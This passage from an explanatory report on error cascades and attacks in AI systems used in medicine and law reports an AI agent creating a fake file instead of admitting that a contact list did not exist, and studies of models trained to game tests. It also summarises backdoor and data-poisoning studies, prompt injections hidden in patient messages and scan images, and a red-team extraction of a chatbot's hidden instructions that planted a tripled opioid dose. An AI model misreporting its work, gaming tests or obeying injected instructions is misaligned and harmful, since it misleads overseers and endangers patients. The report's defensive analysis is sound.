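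When Xie and colleagues derive the condition, they make no exception for chains, although their own results show that one is needed. They estimated β at 0.92 for a chain of five agents, and the claim reached 92% of the agents within five rounds. They call the criterion a "theoretical heuristic", not a calibrated predictor of risk. It can help assess whether a claim will keep circulating in a network with loops. For a pipeline, such as a draft that passes from a model to a doctor to a pharmacy, it is more useful to ask how likely a fault is to survive each handoff.

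The model's curves closely fitted the observed spread, but the "infection" in this test was a harmless, meaningless codeword that agents had no reason to reject. The test is therefore better evidence for the description of how information moves through each network than for the estimates of how readily agents accept a false statement.

### One planted claim in six systems

Xie and colleagues built teams of three or four agents using six popular frameworks, and put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. Some teams included an agent that reviewed the others' work, but this did not reliably stop the spread.

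These results may reflect obedience more than gullibility. Agents are supposed to follow their instructions, and a notice about a data source is hard to check from general knowledge. The results were very different in a second experiment, where the false claim arrived as an ordinary message. On its own, the claim ended up in the final product in 12% of tasks or fewer in nearly every setting. The exception was the MetaGPT framework, at 47% on logic and calculation problems. When the researchers added phrases such as "per company policy" or "verified by admin", the rate rose to 85–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth, CrewAI.

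So in these systems most plain errors disappeared, while errors that seemed authoritative spread. Ordinary errors can gain authority without an attacker, as when a doctor signs a note that contains a model's guess about an allergy.

How far an error spreads also depends on where it enters. In two frameworks with a manager agent and worker agents, a false claim planted with the manager reached every agent. A false claim planted with a worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other, because it could spread only if the manager accepted it. A hospital with limited time for checking should therefore start with the summaries and plans that many later steps use.

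### Tracing each claim to its source

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that sits between the agents and splits each message into individual claims. It records where each claim came from and which claims it has confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from confirmed ones and returns any that contradict them to the sender for correction. In its fastest mode, it passes on the remaining, uncertain claims with a warning label and never counts them as confirmed. In its strictest mode, it checks all of the uncertain claims against outside evidence.

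| | Final result free of the planted claim | Usable and free of it | Average text processed per usable result (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,700 |
| Tracing, fastest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Tracing, strictest mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 |

The strictest mode processed nearly three times as much text as the fastest for a gain of five percentage points. Some results were also weaker than the averages. In one framework, LangGraph, the fastest mode kept out only 58% of the claims presented as company policy.

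Two rival defences kept the claim out of the final result in 79% and 76% of tasks, but mostly by breaking the workflow. Only 11% and 16% of tasks, respectively, produced a usable result without the claim. Counting only infections would have made these defences look more effective than they were.

When the defence could detect suspect claims but not block them, only 3% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2% when there was no defence.

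The defence checked uncertain claims with a small language model and a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves, an advantage that real users often lack. A hospital has good reference works for drug doses, but none that list a particular patient's symptoms. Tracing is still useful for symptoms because it can show that six statements come from one unverified note.

### Chains in which measured errors fell

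In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that passing text between models can reduce errors. They ran 500 chains on ten topics. Half the chains had two models and half had three, and each model saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into claims and scored from 0 to 1 how poorly the claims were supported, using reference facts and a language model as judge.

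In the three-model chains, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, scored separately, also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both can fall together because a later model can lower the hallucination score without making the text more correct, for example by deleting a doubtful sentence or replacing a specific true statement with a vague one. When the researchers followed individual claims from one model to the next, they classed 35% as corrected, 19% as weakened, 11% as deleted, 21% as errors that persisted and 7% as errors that got worse. In about 4% of cases, the next model had damaged or removed a true claim.

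A medical summary that leaves out a true but surprising drug reaction would contain fewer doubtful claims but be more dangerous.

At least part of the improvement may come from the order of the models. GPT-5.3's overall average score equals the average for first answers, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the average for third answers. GPT-5.3 evidently always went first in the main experiment and LLaMA always third, so the score could have fallen just because LLaMA does better on this measure.

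Comparing six orders of the models helps to separate the two explanations. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two, compared with 0.418 when it wrote first. The same model therefore did better, with a lower score, after reading other answers. This difference is a little over half of the fall in the main experiment, so refinement probably helped, but by less than the full fall. The chain was also less factually accurate than a single model that looked up documents before answering.

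### Why one study found spread and the other found correction

The two studies examined different kinds of error. Jamshidi and colleagues let the models make their own mistakes on well-known subjects, where the next model could often produce the right answer itself. In their first experiment, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a fictional workplace, which no model could have prior information about. An error about photosynthesis is more like the errors in the first study. An error about a patient's allergies is more like the planted notice, since the next model has no independent information about the patient.

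The studies also measured different things. An average over all the claims in a text can fall while a particular error remains. In the chains that reduced hallucination, about 52% of the tracked claims were still unsupported in some form after the first handoff, and 44% after the second. If those rates apply to the same claims in turn, roughly a quarter of errors would remain after both. This is far below the 89% or more in the planted-notice experiment, but it is still serious if one of the remaining errors is a wrong dose.

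The purpose of each handoff probably mattered too. A model asked to improve a text may look for mistakes, but an agent asked to build from a specification has less reason to check it, and all later work then depends on that specification.

Network shape seems to have mattered less than what the claim was and how it arrived. Loops and shared conversations spread the planted notice faster, but it also spread through nearly all of the one-way chains. The bare false claims mostly failed to reach the final result in every shape of network.

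Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, write that cascades are more likely under three conditions: agents pass work to each other in free text, they share the same underlying model, and no agent checks the final result against the user's original request. The report's remedy for free text is a form with fixed fields. In its example, an employee asks for a flight to Sydney, and a booking agent that receives the request as a sentence assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office. If the agent instead receives a form with the departure airport left blank, it can stop and ask. As with the medication orders, though, a false entry in the right format would still get through.

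The report also describes an accident in which agents came to treat an invention as fact. In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the group AI Digest, were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was the exported mailing list, instead of reporting that there was no list. The other agents took the file's existence as proof, and the group searched for the contacts for four days while people repeatedly told them that the list did not exist. Using models from more than one company did not stop the error from spreading.

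### When every agent leaves the checking to another

An error shrinks only if somebody looks for it, and agents in teams seem to look less. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents.

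The agents were meant to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose figures that made it impossible to do both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach the 95% target at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 costs an average of $1,445 per patient. Each agent therefore had to miss the detection target or exceed the cost limit.

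Teams gave up more safety than single agents with every model, but the gap varied widely. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. It was about 35 points lower with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 points lower with Opus 4.1 and 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A hospital can't predict how a team will behave from how well the model does alone.

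The researchers then used a language model to read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. On average across the models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the gap to 4 points, a drop of 84%. This is a statistical association, so some other feature of teamwork could have caused both the missing tests and the worse results. The same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

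Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including having agents review each other's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written statement of the safety goals with one agent who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it. The experiment measured a trade-off between safety and cost and did not follow a planted error. It is still relevant to cascades because a team that never tests the assembled program will not find an error in it, whoever made the error.

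### Reassurance gets less scrutiny than alarm

Agents also check some kinds of claim more than others. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw, and gave each model notes from a program that analyses code. Some of the notes were true. Others contained either a false assurance that the code had a necessary safety check or a false alarm that it lacked one.

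When models received false assurances about code, the share of real flaws they found was up to 19 percentage points lower than when they received true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the 11 model configurations. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. It seemed less likely to check the code after an assurance than after a warning that something was missing. Doctors appear to react similarly when software labels a case normal.

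The difference depended mostly on whether the model checked the notes at all. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each note as a separate task, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. On 300 new pairs of functions, showing the model which notes had failed this verification before it judged the code raised its accuracy in cases with false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved by half as much, which could be chance. Telling a model within the main task to treat the notes as unverified was less reliable. The best such instruction raised accuracy by 18 points at first but had no clear effect on new code.

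"No known allergies" is an assurance of this kind. These results suggest that the next agent will usually accept it, even if that agent could find the contradiction elsewhere in the record when asked. A hospital could add a separate step that checks such statements and reports its own result before any agent uses them to prescribe. The step would help only when the record contains evidence against the statement.

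### From a chatbot to a court order

Several readers in a court case could each stop a false citation, as the opposing lawyers did in the Avianca case. But American judges often ask the winning side to draft the order, which leaves fewer people to catch an error. In 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, because it relied on two court decisions that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it. The wife's side found the problem on appeal. By then the husband's lawyer had filed another brief with more false citations, and the court fined her $2,500. The court suspected that AI had produced the false citations but did not establish this.

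When the judge signed the order, the invented decisions gained the authority of a court. A lawyer will probably look up a doubtful citation in an opponent's brief, but has less reason to doubt one in a judge's ruling. The error can also start inside the court. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told a senator that members of their staff had used AI tools to draft rulings that contained serious errors. Both had withdrawn the rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out the problems.

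The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of legal decisions about material that AI invented. It contained more than 500 cases by the end of 2025. The database includes only errors that somebody noticed, so it doesn't show how often false citations get through. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI. A rise in the count could mean that lawyers are checking less, that more of them use AI, or that courts have become better at catching false citations.

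Courts recover from errors fairly often when both sides have competent lawyers, because each side has a reason to check the other's work. There is less protection for people without a lawyer and in cases where only one side appears.

### From one medical note to the next

Text in medical records is easy to copy, and no opposing side checks it. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined about 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system and found that half of all the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient. The study shows how easily a false line could be copied forward, but it doesn't measure how often that happens with AI errors, since most copied text is presumably correct and the notes date from before AI drafting was common.

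Software that writes notes from a recorded conversation can introduce false statements. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues found in *Careless Whisper* (2024) that OpenAI's speech recognition system Whisper had invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of the recordings they tested. Those recordings were not of medical visits, but the Associated Press reported in 2024 that the company Nabla had built a tool for clinicians on Whisper, and that the tool erased the original audio to protect patients' data. Without the audio, a later reader who doubts a sentence can check it only against the memories of the people who were in the room.

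Suppose an AI-drafted note contains a false "no known allergies", and ten more notes follow. Each author has a 90% chance of copying the line from the latest note and a 10% chance of asking the patient and correcting it. Once someone has corrected the line, later authors copy the correction. The chance that all ten notes repeat the error is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and on average about six of them do.

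Even after a correction, the earlier notes still contain the false line. Someone who searches the record may find seven notes that list no allergies and four that list a penicillin allergy, and conclude that the majority is right, even though the seven all come from one draft and are not separate observations. A model that summarises the record could make the same mistake. To prevent this, whoever corrects the latest note would also have to flag the older copies, which is practical only if the software has recorded where each line came from.

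## What changes when the model has been compromised?

When a model falsely writes "no known allergies", the error is usually accidental. Accidental errors tend to occur where a model is weak, such as on rare diseases or patients with incomplete records, and people who use the model for long enough can learn some of its weak spots. An attacker, however, can choose where the errors occur. A tampered model might answer ordinary questions as well as before and give wrong answers only about one drug or one patient.

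Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor in a clinical model, triggered by an unusual phrase that appears in one patient record in 100,000. Before buying the model, a hospital tests it on 10,000 ordinary records. The chance that none contains the trigger is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The hospital would need about 300,000 records for a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Even then it might not recognise the backdoor. If the model is normally right 95% of the time, a test of that size would produce about 15,000 ordinary errors and only about three from the backdoor.

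Trust calibrated on past accuracy gives no protection against a backdoor. The hospital's 95% accuracy figure is correct, and the backdoor changes it by at most 0.001 percentage points, but it applies only to cases like those in the test.

The attacker can write the trigger phrase into the record of a chosen patient, or into thousands of records on the same day, so the fault rate of one in 100,000 holds only until the attack starts. If the phrase appeared only by chance, a fault this rare would do little harm, and the hospital would be right to worry more about ordinary errors.

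The possibility of compromise also weakens the argument for letting a model decide alone on the grounds that it makes fewer errors than doctors. The trials behind that argument involved no attackers, so they can't show how models and doctors compare under attack. Adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically solve the problem, because an attacker can tamper with the routine answers that doctors check least. The reviewer's best protection is information that the attacker could not alter, such as a conversation with the patient.

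### Poisoned training data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Oermann and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, by adding medical misinformation written by AI. According to NYU Langone, where Oermann works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, and the most popular open benchmarks failed to detect the poisoned models. The team also showed how someone could hide a fake article in a web page's code, where human visitors wouldn't see it but a program collecting training text might.

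This kind of poison needs no trigger. It makes the model more likely to give harmful answers to anyone who asks about the subject. A hospital could discover the fault by testing that subject thoroughly, but it is hard to know which subject to test.

Oermann's team also built a checker that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the malicious content. At that rate, it would miss about one harmful statement in 12, and the detection rate doesn't measure how many correct statements the checker would flag by mistake.

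A share of 0.001% amounts to more documents as the training data grows, so an attacker might need far more of them to poison a larger model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

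Models of every size learned from 250 documents to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training data, yet the attack worked about as well on them. At 0.001% of the same data, the attacker would need about 1,500 documents of that length. Someone who can publish web pages could produce either number, as long as the developer collects those pages and doesn't filter them out. Souly and colleagues assumed that the attacker could place documents in the training data.

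The backdoor also made the model produce only gibberish, which a doctor would notice. Giving a plausible wrong dose is a more complicated behaviour and might take more documents to teach. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into a safe assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch to German. Goh and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which backdoors persisted through safety training, but Souly and colleagues point out that those backdoors were not planted during the initial training. So it is unclear whether 250 web pages could make a finished medical assistant give a dangerous answer.

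Attackers can also target fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

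In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o on patient notes paired with sound advice and another on notes paired with harmful advice. The version trained on sound advice recommended vaccines in 99.5% of cases, and the poisoned version in 20.4%. In another pair of models, poisoning raised the share of answers recommending a dangerous drug combination from 0.5% to 60.2%.

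On MedQA, a common benchmark of medical exam questions, the clean version in that second pair scored 80.8% and the poisoned version scored 80.2%. On another benchmark, PubMedQA, the poisoned version scored 61.2%, which was 6.5 percentage points lower than the clean version. But a clean model that the researchers had fine-tuned for a different task scored 61.6%, so a buyer would have had little reason to find the lower score suspicious.

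The benchmarks in this experiment tested the wrong thing. These models had no hidden trigger, and a few questions about vaccines or drug combinations would have exposed them. The attack also required a lot of poisoned examples, so the attacker would probably have to be an insider or a supplier of training data. Yang and colleagues found that poisoning left larger changes in the model's weights (its learned parameters). This may eventually help with detection, but a hospital that rents a model over the internet can't inspect its weights.

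An attacker who can edit a model's weights can compromise it without poisoning its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes planting false medical facts by altering 1.1% of a model's weights, while the model kept its performance on other medical tasks. Hospitals often prefer models they can download and run themselves, because patient data then stays on site. Goh and colleagues warn that a downloaded model may already contain such changes, and want suppliers to provide a verifiable record of its origin and any modifications.

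### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that an apparently sensible precaution, mixing suspect data with plenty of clean data, can make a backdoor stronger. Their experiment builds on earlier work showing that a model can pass a behavior to a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data.

Researchers told a small model, Qwen3-8B, to respond only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training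 for just as long on only the lists written for Michael did not have this effect.

Clarke and colleagues argue that the poisoned lists always pair the name Michael with a request for numbers, so either could be the cause of the German. The request makes up much more of each example, so training mostly ties the habit to the request. People rarely ask for number lists in ordinary conversation, so the habit stays hidden. The clean lists contain the same kind of request without the habit, which makes the name the better explanation.

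They express this in a simple statistical model. Let *m* be the number of poisoned examples and *n* the number of clean ones, and let *q* measure how similar the two kinds of task are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The share of the habit that appears in ordinary conversation when the trigger is present is

*L* = 1 / [1 + *c*/*m* + *c*/(*a* + *qn*)].

Here *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. Clarke and colleagues chose *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as an illustration. With those values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%, but adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The formula reproduces the general pattern of the results, but it doesn't explain why another small model learned the habit from poisoned lists alone once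 there were enough of them.

The effect also occurred with more harmful behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of gaming a test, each with an instruction that encouraged it. Under that instruction, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned (harmful or hostile to human interests), compared with 4.3% before the training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary instruction it stayed at 4.5%, so a tester who used only ordinary instructions would have missed the change.

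These experiments used only two small language models and a small program that recognises handwritten digits, and the researchers made the poison themselves. Clean data also doesn't always strengthen poison. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which making a quarter of the data clean nearly stopped a hidden habit from spreading, and in Souly and colleagues' experiments the amount of clean data hardly mattered. Still, a hospital can't rely on clean data to dilute the poison. It might buy examples from a supplier, fine-tune a trial model on them and find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor when it mixes them with its own notes. Testing the finished model is therefore better than testing each batch of data separately, although the tests still have to include the trigger.

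### Instructions hidden in the input

An attacker who can't access the training data may still be able to change the model's input. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools already in use that look up documents or act as agents, instructions planted in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 12 conversations between a patient and a chatbot. They ran each three times on three smaller commercial models, with and without malicious text added to the patient's message. Some of the added text cited invented studies or guidelines. The models gave unsafe or unsuitable advice in 102 of the 108 altered conversations and in 4 of the 108 unaltered ones. The bad advice persisted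 in 75 of the altered conversations when the patient asked a follow-up question two turns later. The harmful recommendations ranged from red ginseng for high blood pressure to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

The researchers then tried the thalidomide case on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the leading models of autumn 2025. The models recommended the drug in 14 of 15 runs with the malicious text, and in none without it. Fifteen runs of a single case are too few to estimate a general failure rate, and newer models may do better or worse. But the result shows that leading models could fail on one of the best-known dangers in medicine.

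The attacker in this study needs considerable access. In the main experiment, the researchers' software changed the patient's message on its way to the model. In the test of leading models, code in the user's browser changed the message, as a malicious extension might. Someone who can rewrite a message in the browser can probably rewrite the reply on the screen too, and wouldn't need to mislead the model. The study is more useful as a sign that models accept invented medical evidence in their input, because such evidence could also arrive in a document the model looks up.

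*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks that need less access. The researchers gave medical images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer to four models from 2024, and inserted an instruction to describe the organ as healthy. The instruction was sometimes in the text that accompanied the image and sometimes in the image itself, in letters too small or faint for people to notice easily. An attacker could do this without access to the model or the hospital's computers, for example by altering a scan at an outside clinic before the hospital receives it.

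| | Cancers missed without the instruction | Cancers missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Telling a second copy of the model to look for malicious content did not solve the problem. An instruction to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%, but did not protect the other three models.

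Even without the attack, these models missed too many cancers to be useful. But the growths in the images looked highly suspicious, so a radiologist who read the scan first would probably notice that the model's answer was wrong. That protection would disappear if the hospital let the model clear scans as normal without a radiologist.

### Package names that a model invents

Sometimes an attacker can exploit a model's ordinary errors without tampering with the model. Programmers build software partly from packages, ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public collections. A language model may recommend a package that doesn't exist, much as ChatGPT invented court decisions in the Avianca case. Usually the installation fails and the programmer looks for something else.

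Many package collections let anyone register an unused name. An attacker who discovers that a model repeatedly generates the same nonexistent package name can publish malicious code under it. The next programmer who trusts the recommendation installs the attacker's code. An agent with permission to install packages might do so before anyone reads the name.

Searching for the source would have exposed the fake court decisions, but it doesn't help here because the attacker has made the package real. A programmer has to find out who published it, how long it has existed and whether established projects use it. A company can also restrict installations to packages its staff have already checked, which works even if a programmer believes the model completely.

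The attack depends on the model repeating the same invented name, because otherwise an attacker couldn't guess which name to register. Suppose programmers ask a model a common question 50,000 times a month, and it recommends the same invented package in one answer in 1,000. Registering that name once gives the attacker about 50 chances a month, and more if other models invent the same name. A false answer that seems too rare to matter to any one programmer may still be worth an attacker's time.

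### The Utah prescribing pilot

Around the start of 2026, Utah became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor's direct approval. The state waived its usual rules for a pilot run by Doctronic, a New York company that also runs a telehealth clinic and a public medical chatbot. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the pilot covered 190 common medicines at launch and excluded painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the system would then handle that class alone.

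Doctronic told the state that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. This figure may be a fair measure of ordinary performance, but it is not evidence of how the system behaves when somebody tries to deceive it.

In January 2026, Mindgard, a British company that sells AI security testing, tried to deceive Doctronic's public chatbot. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* reports that its researchers got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, then gave it fake announcements from health authorities. The chatbot accepted a false claim that regulators had suspended COVID-19 vaccines and a false new standard dose of the opioid OxyContin, 30 mg every 12 hours. That dose is triple the typical level for most adults, according to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*.

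The false dose then reached the summary that the chatbot writes for a doctor to read before a video consultation requested by a patient. The researchers posed as a patient with chronic back pain who wanted only the standard dose, and the summary recommended starting the patient on 30 mg every 12 hours. A doctor would have seen this as the system's recommendation, with no sign that the patient had prompted it. The chatbot also stored the summary as medical history, so the false dose carried over into later chats on the same account.

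Mindgard did not extend the test to a real consultation or prescription, so nobody knows whether a doctor would have followed the note. The attack also affected only the researchers' own accounts. To use it, someone would have to deceive their own doctor or get into another patient's account.

Mindgard sent Doctronic its findings on 23 January. An employee replied that the company had passed them to its internal team, but automated messages twice marked the request as closed. Mindgard published its report on 3 March.

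Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, replied that the Utah system was different from the chatbot Mindgard had tested. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, he said it takes medicines from the patient's records, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed and can't alter the dose. It checks doses against outside databases and refers anything unusual to a doctor. Someone might persuade the chatbot to say it would triple a dose, but this would not change the prescription. Utah's AI office said it had anticipated such risks and built several safeguards into the pilot. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said his company couldn't prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

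The reply is convincing about the tripled dose, if the system works as Pavelle describes. Limiting renewals to drugs and doses already on record is the kind of control security engineers recommend. Doctronic also excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin from all its programmes. But Mindgard didn't test these safeguards, so the evidence for them comes from the company and the state.

Pavelle's reply is less convincing about the doctor's note. He told Axios that outside Utah a licensed physician reviews every prescription before authorising it. But the altered note would mislead that physician, and it could contain a false guideline for a drug that Doctronic does prescribe. Pavelle also described the manipulation as limited to a single session, whereas Mindgard found that the stored note influenced later sessions.

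The safeguards also can't establish whether a patient should still be taking a medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) explains in a memo that pharmacy dispensing records may lack recent laboratory results, new diagnoses and allergic reactions. Without a fuller record, the system has to rely on the patient for much of this information. A patient who wants a renewal could hide a side effect, although they could also hide it from a doctor.

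The May 2026 memo recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to connect their medical records or take a free video appointment. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and asking patients on certain blood thinners about bleeding before every renewal. These changes address missing information and risky drugs, but they wouldn't stop someone from manipulating the chatbot.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, in the first results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the other 9%, or about 6.5% of all requests. These results are useful evidence about honest patients, but like the hospital's test of 10,000 records, they don't show how the system behaves under attack. An invited attack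 on the Utah system would reveal more about its security than thousands of additional routine renewals.

Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked Utah to halt Doctronic's pilot for renewing prescriptions with AI. In July doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but the company expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state kept the programme but dropped two drugs. In October another company, Nolla Health, began a Utah pilot in which AI writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

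Reducing review as good results accumulate makes sense for accidental errors, but it protects less against an attacker, who can behave normally at first and wait until fewer doctors are checking. A random 10% check has a 90% chance of missing a single manipulated prescription. If someone manipulated 22, it would have about a 90% chance of including at least one, but by then the patients might already have used the medicine. Limits on which drugs and doses the software can send to a pharmacy don't have this weakness, because they apply to every prescription however long the system has been running.

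## Which measures make people accept right answers and reject wrong ones?

A dose limit works even when nobody is paying attention, but a diagnosis still depends on a doctor who can tell good advice from bad. Many measures help people only to accept good advice or only to reject bad advice. For example, a notice telling doctors never to believe the model would end overreliance, but it would also end any benefit from the model. Each measure therefore has to be judged on both overreliance and underreliance.

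### A traffic light for advice

Qazi and colleagues' first trial showed that AI training doesn't stop doctors from following wrong advice. They tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). In this trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks and a coloured light for each recommendation, and scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

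According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the light's colour. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if all three models were 100% confident, and orange otherwise.

The 7.6 points are an average over six cases, and the trial's abstract doesn't separate the cases with right advice from those with wrong advice. If the nudge made no difference where the advice was right, it raised scores by about 15 points where the advice was wrong. But it may also have led physicians to reject some good advice. A loss of 4 points on the right cases and a gain of 19 on the wrong ones would produce about the same average.

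In a clinic, far fewer than half of a good model's recommendations are wrong. If one in 50 is wrong, the first version of the nudge raises the average score by 0.3 points, and the second lowers it by about 3.5.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure, because the same physicians saw both. The figure might even have counteracted the effect of the light, since *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites several studies in which people relied on a system more after learning how accurate it was.

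### When the three models share an error

Averaging confidence ratings can hide one model's low confidence. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 90%, two models are 99% confident in a recommendation, and the third is only 75% confident. The average is 91% and the light is orange. A doctor might learn more from seeing the lowest rating.

If all three models share an error, the light is orange or even green for a wrong answer. The trial probably understates this risk, because the researchers inserted the errors into the ChatGPT-5.1 advice that GPT-5.1 was rating. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be checking its own mistakes. The other two models come from different companies, but the more their errors correlate with GPT-5.1's, the less their ratings help catch its mistakes.

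Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a doctor without the light misses 25 of them. With the light, the doctor catches 90% of the wrong recommendations marked red but only 20% of the others, because the other colours are reassuring. If the light marks 30 of the 50 errors red, the doctor misses 19. If the models share more of their errors and the light marks only 10 red, the doctor misses 33, more than without the light. In this example, the light has to mark at least 22 of the 50 errors red to reduce the number the doctor misses.

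### Alerts only when something looks wrong

A hospital could remove the green light and show an alert only when a recommendation looks doubtful. This interrupts doctors less, but they may come to treat the absence of an alert as a green light. The alerts also work only if doctors take them seriously. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. In the Kenyan trial, officers often ignored all or part of good advice.

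As a model improves, alerts that warn people about its mistakes have to improve too, or a larger share of them will be false alarms. Suppose an alert catches 60% of wrong recommendations and also goes off for 5% of right ones. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, about 39% of the alerts are justified. If only 10 are wrong, that share falls to about 11%.

An alert is also more useful if it gives the doctor something specific to check. "Low confidence" could refer to any part of a recommendation, but a doctor who reads "this dose assumes normal kidneys, and there is no recent blood test" knows to check the patient's kidney function.

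### Warnings and stated uncertainty

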